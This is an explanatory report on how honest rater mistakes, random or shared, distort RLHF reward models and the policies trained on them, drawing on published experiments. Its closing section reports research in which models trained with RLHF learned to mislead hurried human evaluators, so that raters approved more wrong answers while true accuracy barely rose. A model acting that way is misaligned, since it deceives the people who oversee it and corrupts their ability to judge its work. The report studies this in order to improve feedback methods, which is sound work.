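# How Well-Intentioned but Mistaken Human Feedback Degrades AI Training Signals

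## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what those models write. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests, but most people can choose between two answers. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

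The method has no step for checking whether a choice was right. A rater, someone a developer pays or recruits to judge responses, may read carefully, answer honestly and still pick the worse response. Training then uses that label like any other. Its effect depends on the steps between the rater's choice and the finished model.

### One preference pair, from click to policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that Anthropic used for its early models. A crowd worker typed a message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strong the preference was. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest preference strength and weighted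 the rest equally. Each remaining comparison became a preference pair, which included the prompt, the two responses, and a label marking the better one, but not the rater's reasons.

Other developers get more pairs from each prompt a rater reads. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, people ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so a rater who misreads the prompt can mislabel up to 36 pairs at once.

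The pairs train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it gives any response a single number. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B has the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

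Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them most, which corrects the scores if the label is right but makes them worse if it is wrong.

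Over many labels, the gap should settle where the prediction matches the raters' split. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the gap settles near 1. The formula has no term for rater error, so the reward model learns the same gap whether A is only slightly better and opinions differ, or A is plainly better and 27 raters misread the question.

The last stage changes the policy, as the field calls the language model under training. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Both companies used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and both subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

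$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{reward model}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, but it can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it. Even a strong penalty limits only how far the policy moves, not whether it learns the raters' errors. If the starting model already produces some of the responses that raters wrongly favour, the policy can produce more of them with little increase in the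 penalty.

This stage also lets a few labels affect training on many prompts. Bai and colleagues ran it on 137,000 prompts from their human-feedback data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. The reward model alone graded the new responses. When a rater wrongly picks response A, the label raises the score of whatever features set A apart, and the policy then earns reward for those features on prompts that the rater never saw.

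Some developers skip part of this process. Direct preference optimisation, one of the variants that *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) lists, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Other developers leave the policy unchanged, generate several responses, and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Wrong labels affect the results of both methods too.

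### Who gives the feedback, and what they are asked

Paid raters supply most of the comparisons in the published work. Bai and colleagues let their crowd workers decide what "helpful" meant and chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they conversed with the model, without measuring the accuracy of their labels. Ouyang and colleagues were stricter, screening about 40 contractors, writing detailed instructions and answering questions in a shared chat room. But most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to judge on behalf of strangers whose intentions they could only infer. The researchers acknowledged that these inferences might be wrong.

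Users give feedback while using a product for their own tasks. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the two common forms: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, and an occasional choice between two responses side by side. Nobody trains these users or gives them criteria, but they know what they wanted, which a paid rater has to guess. Some products use these judgments for training, and others use them only to compare models.

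Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and report whether it did. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States to do this. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two responses and chose the *more* harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They trained their reward model to give the chosen response a lower score than the other.

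### What people still judge in 2026

Developers now use human judgments alongside two other training signals. Where a program can check an answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly. Where it cannot, another language model may compare the responses, which is called AI feedback. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture from the same course, Lambert places human preferences where there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. In practice, a single reply can mix questions of preference with questions of fact. A long reply about a medical symptom has both a tone and factual claims, nobody has written a program to check those claims, and the rater judges all of it with one click. Sincere mistakes are most likely in such replies, where a right answer exists but only a person is checking for it.

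The large developers still pay for such judgments. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, a disclosure required by European law, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs button or files a feedback report. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Both companies also train on text from their own models.

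Neither summary gives the share of human judgments. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these disclosures, gave both a D+ for usefulness. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many newcomers skip human data because collecting it is expensive and laborious.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a reward model trained on people's choices between plans for recovering from harm. When an AI agent operating a computer needs such a plan, the system picks the one the model scores highest. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes grading criteria for long research reports. Its training combined a reward for matching human preferences with a quality score from another language model. This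 combination predicted people's choices best, but the human reward alone came close. People no longer grade the final output in such a design, but their judgments shape the grading criteria, so a mistake they share can end up in the automatic grader.

### Sincere mistakes

A sincere mistake is a wrong judgment from someone who was trying to answer the question correctly. One test is whether the rater would take the judgment back after seeing the evidence. Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but the workers still often preferred responses with web links that led nowhere. They had not clicked the links, and presumably did not want dead ones.

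The question raters are asked can itself cause errors. In an early version of Anthropic's red-teaming task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the *less* harmful response. This confused some workers and often led to errors in the data.

A miscalibrated rater's stated confidence, or use of a scale, does not match the facts. For example, a rater might mark "much better" on pairs where they are right six times in ten, or a red-teamer might score every mild rudeness as a complete success. Such raters may be no worse than their colleagues at picking the better response, but their miscalibration still affects the data. A rule like Anthropic's, which discards the weakest preferences, keeps an overconfident rater's guesses in the training data and removes a cautious rater's.

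Carelessness, cheating and sabotage can all produce the same wrong labels. A careless rater does not make the effort. A cheat takes the pay without doing the work, for instance by clicking at random. A saboteur knows the right answer and deliberately gives the wrong one. Attention checks and dismissals are reasonable responses to carelessness and cheating, but they do little about a diligent rater who believes a false statement.

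The label rarely shows which of these happened. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair in Anthropic's published data in which a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of sensible advice. Ten reward models, all trained on data that included this label, scored "That's a tough one" 5.86 points lower than the advice on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the recorded choice had a probability of about 0.3%. The label is almost certainly wrong, but we don't know whether the worker slipped, hurried, or carried over the reversed instruction from the red-teaming task.

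For training, the pattern of mistakes matters as much as their cause. A random mistake, such as a slip of the finger, is independent of other raters' mistakes and of the features of the response. A shared mistake is one that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item, as with the dead links.

### What the early agreement figures show

The early projects had no answer key, so they measured how often people gave the same judgment. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure comes from about 320 examples, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward models also did worse on it than on the full test set. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the OpenAI contractors who labelled the training data.

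These numbers are old and describe judgments of much weaker models than today's, but they were not unusual for their time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Newer figures are hard to find. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

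If each pair has one better response, then whenever two people disagree, one of them is wrong. Agreement of 63% therefore means that at least 37% of the pairs received a wrong judgment, but the agreement rate doesn't show which group made the error. The researchers might have been right every time and the workers 63% of the time, or the reverse. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about three-quarters of the time. Some pairs may have no better response, and disagreement on those doesn't mean that anyone is wrong.

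Ouyang and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate among the researchers on the earlier summarisation project, no higher than the rate among the contractors hired for their own study, which is a reason not to treat researchers' judgments as the answer key. Ouyang's team also hired a second group of labellers, without a screening test, to evaluate the finished models. That group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, which casts doubt on agreement as a measure of skill.

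Part of the disagreement looks random. In the summarisation project, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained on the choices of many crowd workers, and its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' own choices did. One would expect both results if individual mistakes partly cancel when many judgments are pooled. Shared mistakes do not cancel, and they raise agreement, because two raters who both choose the response with the dead link count as agreeing.

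## What random mistakes and shared mistakes do to a reward model

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels noise, and they studied it for decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human preferences. Training can still work despite many scattered mistakes if there are enough labels. Far fewer mistakes can do lasting damage when they all fall on the same kind of item, and more labels from the same raters do not repair it.

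### Three kinds of noise

Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Angluin and Laird (1988) illustrated this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official sees each traveller and then the result of a search, but some searches miss a smuggler's goods, and others turn up contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. Angluin and Laird proved that the official can still learn a nearly correct rule by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, provided that fewer than half of the labels are wrong on average, because at exactly half the labels contain no information.

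The proof also shows how much harder the noise makes it to tell the correct rule from a worse one. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. The correct rule then disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%. The official has to detect a difference of six percentage points, instead of ten with perfect labels. In general, flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the difference by $1-2e$.

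Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the true answer. A red-teamer might overlook 30% of harmful responses but wrongly report only 5% of harmless ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, combines the two error rates into one index, $J$, equal to one minus their sum. The red-teamer's $J$ is 0.65. A judge who guesses has a $J$ of zero, and if both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is again $1-2e$. In a preference pair, the true answer is only whether the better response came first or second, so the usual class-conditional mistake is a habit of favouring one side of the screen. Showing the responses in random order keeps that habit from favouring any particular kind of response.

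Instance-dependent noise varies with the item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that preference data usually has this kind of noise, because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. It can have two causes. Some items are hard, and raters do little better than guess on them. On other items, a feature of the wrong response attracts raters, such as a confident tone or an impressive list of web links. Only the second cause produces shared mistakes, because the wrong labels then all favor the same feature.

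### What random flips do to a score

The effect of uniform noise on a reward model follows from a short calculation. Suppose that raters who made no mistakes would choose response A 80% of the time, with the other 20% preferring B as a matter of taste. Call this true preference $p$. Now let each rater, with probability $e$, record the opposite of what they would have chosen on a careful reading. A label for A can arise in two ways: the rater favours A and records it correctly, or favours B and slips. The observed preference is therefore

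$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true 80% preference for A becomes $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8$, or 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.75. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap is only slightly more than half what it should be.

| Flip rate | Observed preference for A | Score gap | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
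|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 70% | 38% | −0.49 | more labels confirm the wrong answer |

The last column is a rough guide to labeling costs. The number of labels needed to distinguish a preference from an even split is proportional to the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50%. Most projects can therefore afford the extra labels needed when the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%. A rise from 30% to 40% requires four times as many labels for the same certainty.

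Random flips also compress large differences more than small ones. If one label in five is flipped, no response can win more than 80% of the labels, however bad the alternative is. Suppose careful raters would reject a dangerous medical error 99% of the time and a clumsy sentence 80% of the time. Without mistakes, the score gaps would be 4.60 and 1.39. With 20% flips, they are 1.35 and 0.75. The order is the same, but the penalty for the dangerous error is now less than twice the penalty for the clumsy sentence, when it should be more than three times as large. A policy that has to trade one quality against another may then give too little weight to the serious fault.

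### When the mistakes point the same way

The bottom row of the table shows a shared mistake. Suppose a confident wrong answer misleads raters 70% of the time on questions about drug doses. The observed preference for the correct answer falls to 38%, and the reward model scores the correct answer below the wrong one. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same raters would make the 38% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

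An overall accuracy figure can hide shared mistakes. If a programme's raters get 15% of labels wrong on most items, but 70% wrong on one kind of item that makes up a tenth of the data, the overall error rate is 20.5%. That is almost the same as in a programme where a fifth of all labels are wrong at random, but the shared mistakes reverse a tenth of the rankings, while the random ones leave every ranking intact.

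Pan and colleagues make the same point using the training loss, for reward models that learn from ratings of single responses. The expected loss on an item is the average of the loss against the true label and the loss against the wrong label, each weighted by the chance that the item gets that label. When most of the labels are wrong, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to predict the wrong label.

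Most projects collect only one label per pair, so nobody sees raters split 70 to 30 on a particular item. Instead, the reward model pools labels across pairs that share a feature, such as the dead web links that Anthropic's early raters rewarded.

Computer scientists have also studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses where the errors go. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that learning then fails if the error rate is as high as the inaccuracy one is willing to accept. A 5% error rate in the worst places would rule out any guarantee of 95% accuracy, whereas a learner can overcome an error rate of almost 50% if the errors are scattered at random. Sincere raters are not trying to mislead the learner, so their shared mistakes will rarely fall in the worst places. But the gap between 5% and 50% shows that an error rate means little without some knowledge of where the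 errors fall.

### Majority votes and correlated raters

Asking several people about each item is the obvious remedy, and for random mistakes it works. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

With 25 such raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Watson and Floridi (2016) point out in *Crowdsourced science* that when jurors are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. One rater is therefore more reliable than a panel on items that mislead most people. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 32% of cases with five raters and about 15% with 25.

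Real crowds judge both kinds of item. In Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classified photographs of galaxies, an average of 38 people looked at each object, and their verdicts matched those of professional astronomers more than 90% of the time. Yet Watson and Floridi report that the volunteers classified too many galaxies as anticlockwise spirals and too many as elliptical. The arms of a distant spiral look blurred, so it looks elliptical to almost everyone. Adding volunteers could not have removed these errors. The astronomers found them by examining the results and corrected for them.

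The 84% figure also depends on the raters being independent. Suppose that half the time the five raters all follow the same reading of the instructions and so give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they judge separately. The majority is now right 77% of the time, and half the benefit of the extra raters has gone. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the Kish design effect. If $n$ people have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their answers, they are worth

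$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. The five raters in this example have a correlation of 0.5 and count as 1.7.

Even a weak correlation between raters matters in a large group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and who therefore count as only about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preferences for AI training, so the example only illustrates the formula.

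When raters' errors are correlated, an estimate is less precise than a developer would expect from the number of labels, so the developer may trust it too much. Bias is a separate problem. It shifts the estimate itself, even if every rater works alone, and high agreement among raters does not rule it out. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, warns that labelling errors can distort a study's conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are both high.

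### Could working conditions shift raters' judgments?

Raters who work for the same contractor may share long hours and upsetting material as well as instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this strain could change raters' preferences, so that people under sustained distress come to favour responses that validate feelings at once and delay practical advice. If so, part of a chatbot's emotional style might come from its raters' distress.

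Their model of the effect is simple. Let $p_0$ be the preference for a response among raters in their ordinary state, $f$ the fraction of labels that come from raters under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain changes the preference. The observed preference is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain adds 15 percentage points to their preference for validating responses, the overall preference rises by three points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the validating response a score advantage of 0.12. That hardly matters for one pair, but across every conversation about grief or loneliness it would consistently reward the validating style, and optimisation could enlarge the effect.

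This is a hypothesis, and the values of $f$ and $\delta$ are invented for illustration. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive material, and much less is known about people who rank chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have not shown that the effect occurs in any real system.

They say the hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after adjusting for changes in topic, model and instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within a working session. Drift that remained after those adjustments and followed recent exposure to distressing prompts would support it. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation rises with the total time spent on distressing prompts. Outsiders cannot check this because it requires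 records of who labelled what and when, but a company that runs a feedback programme may already have them. Proving that strain caused the drift would require an ethical review, then a controlled experiment with stressed and unstressed raters.

Confirming that judgments drift would not show which ones were mistaken. Rested raters might undervalue warmth in a conversation about a bereavement, so someone would have to decide on other grounds which group to believe.

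### Experiments that vary the amount of noise

The simplest way to test the theory is to reverse a known fraction of the labels in a set of preference pairs and train on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model and treated its choices as correct by definition, so they knew every mistake in their data. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of those choices and used the pairs to train small language models to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. They used the same reward model to measure how often each trained model beat its starting version.

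Raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training was still worthwhile at 45%, where the models won more than half of their comparisons, but not at 50%. The models had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact thresholds are mainly of historical interest. The curve has the shape one would expect from the factor $1-2e$, since the signal is weak by 40% and gone at 50%.

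Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: labels flipped uniformly at random, labels flipped more often on close pairs, and labels flipped by adding random error to each response's score. At equal rates all three did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three was a shared mistake, which would systematically reverse some rankings. Even on the closest pairs, the better response was at least as likely as the worse one to be labeled as preferred.

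In a later experiment, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's published preference data, about 160,000 pairs, with up to half of the labels swapped at random. The average score gap between the better and worse responses halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller of two models, and with 33% swapped in the larger. The flip-rate formula gives 25% for close pairs. But accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the better response higher, barely changed. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points.

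The theory also explains this, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher, and random flips shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had found the same pattern across several public datasets: accuracy held up while the predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. An auditor who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large amount of random noise.

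Random noise can also make a reward model favor longer responses. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As labels become less informative about quality, the model relies more on features that are easy to detect, such as length. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

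The clearest evidence that the location of mistakes matters comes from a variation in which Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the pairs with the clearest winners left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. The noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment also fell more heavily on close pairs and did no extra harm, but it made those labels unreliable, whereas Wu made every one of them wrong. Wu's result is bad news for feedback programmes because raters are also most likely to be misled on close pairs.

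In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made label flips depend on features of the text. They used a small model with randomly chosen settings to select which labels to reverse, based on properties such as the length of the two responses. A language model with a billion parameters, trained directly on the pairs, distinguished better from worse responses 68% of the time without added flips, 62% with 10% flips, and 52% with 40%, which is close to guessing. The six-point loss at 10% is far larger than the 0.9 points in Wu's experiment with random swaps, although the models, data and training methods all differ. When the model's writing was compared with that of its starting version, its win rate fell from 67% to 56% at 20% flips, then recovered to 64% at 40%. Xu and colleagues do not explain the recovery.

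*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and consistent rating errors in one simulation. It trained a program to predict simulated people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges, while replacing a growing share of those people with faulty raters. Some faulty raters gave ratings that varied widely at random. Others consistently rated too high or too low, or kept all their ratings within a narrow range. The consistent distortions did more damage, and with half the people replaced, the program explained less than 40% of the variation in ratings.

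### Wrong reference answers in training with checkable rewards

Human mistakes can also affect training with checkable rewards. A program, rather than a rater, compares each answer with a reference, but people often wrote the references. By 2025, though, several studies had reported that this kind of training hardly needs correct references. In one, a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on right ones.

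Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 20 "wrong" answers from that study's data by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After a fuller check with help from language models, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

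Trained on these, the same model did 8.5% to 10% worse on three sets of competition mathematics problems than it did when trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The earlier gains had therefore come partly from correct answers in the supposedly wrong data and partly from practice in formatting, which does not require correct answers. Even with a tenth of the answers wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower, and it kept falling as the share grew.

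The wrong answers came from an untrained copy of the same model, so the model in training could easily produce them again. During training, it earned more than twice as much reward for matching wrong answers as for matching right ones and explored fewer alternatives. Human feedback carries a similar risk if raters approve of mistakes that the policy already tends to make.

Zhu and Kang then tested real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 that were wrong. Five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic result in this group, because the errors are real and the models are large. However, the tasks each had one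 checkable answer, and Zhu and Kang leave open whether open-ended tasks are as sensitive.

### Why studies disagree about how much noise training can tolerate

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because their noise percentages measure different things. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test when trained on the original labels and 0.757 when half of them were random. This is a much milder condition than the 50% flipped labels that ruined the models of Gao and colleagues, because a random label is sometimes right. With two possible answers, making half the labels random reverses only a quarter of them. Raters in this study used a scale with more than two points, so the conversion is not exact. The same study also tested what it calls a systematic shift and found almost no effect, but this shift moved ratings up as often as down, so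 it does not represent a mistake that raters share.

Whether errors repeat matters as much as how many there are. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and corrupted the results of the tests that graded them. It introduced new random errors each time a problem came up, so a response that unfairly lost its reward in one round could earn it in the next. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, produces the same wrong verdict every time. The title's claim is fair for errors that vary in this way, but the paper states that its controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, and a rater's false belief is one of these.

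Results also vary with the model and the training setup. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a Qwen model with seven billion parameters that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at a reversal rate of 30%, which in theory should only slow learning. In another study in the review, reversing the rewards for all responses to a question did little harm at rates up to 15%, while reversing the rewards for just 10% of individual responses lowered scores by three to five points. In a third study, random flips lowered scores by anywhere from almost nothing to 31 points, but part of the drop may have come from the absence of clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one step of training can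 change the model.

Real preference data often has enough apparent noise for these differences to matter. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. Pan and colleagues ran error-detection software on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in each, including 39% in Anthropic's. Such software flags labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, so it counts unusual tastes as errors and can miss a mistake that most raters share. A developer can find out how many random mistakes a particular training setup can tolerate by flipping some of the labels and retraining. No such general test exists for shared mistakes, because the developer first has to guess which feature is misleading the raters.

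## Choosing questions that raters can judge

A developer can predict some shared mistakes before collecting any labels. Raters can judge a response properly only if they understand the subject, have time to check the response and can see the relevant facts. Otherwise, they usually still answer, but judge by something easier to notice, such as how confident the response sounds. Most people notice the same things, so they often make similar mistakes.

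### Testing a question before collecting labels

The simplest test is a trial on items with trusted answers. The developer samples each kind of item, recruits the sort of rater who will do the main job, and gives them the same screen, time limit and sources. The developer can go ahead with any kind of item that these raters judge correctly 90% of the time. If they are right about half the time or less, collecting more labels will not help, and the developer has to change the question, the raters or what the raters can see.

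A few dozen items of each kind are too few. With 100 items, a measured accuracy of 60% could mean a true accuracy of about 50% to 70%, so the raters might still be guessing. With 400 items, the range narrows to 55% to 65%. Asking more people about the same 100 items helps less than adding items, because items vary in difficulty.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 475 crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The workers could search the web. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority view of the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five workers would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the mistakes clustered on particular sentences, where adding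 more raters helps little.

Where no trusted answers exist, a developer can test raters by planting mistakes. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. When other programmers reviewed the altered code, the researchers knew which of these bugs the reviewers had missed. The same method would work with a wrong dose in a medical answer or a false date in a history answer. Planted mistakes are an imperfect substitute for real ones, though, as the bugs in this study were more severe and harder to spot than the model's own.

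### Missing expertise

The programmers who reviewed that code came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet language models caught substantially more of the planted bugs. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Screening raters by years of experience would not have closed the knowledge gaps, because someone can write Python for years without using a given library.

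Crowd workers face the same problem with everyday facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd workers, who could not use the internet, then chose between a persuasive response that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The workers were judging somebody else's belief, so their mistakes came from not knowing which response was true rather than from vanity.

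Crowd workers may also struggle with questions about conduct. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 AI assistant responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average. The researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time. This is weak evidence that o3 was right, because the researchers had designed the test.

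### Too little time

A rater who runs out of time has to trust the response's account of the evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether training teaches a model to exploit this.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. A language model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage.

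The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

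| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, but raters approved their answers between 6 and 14 percentage points more often. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on the reading task with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on programming.

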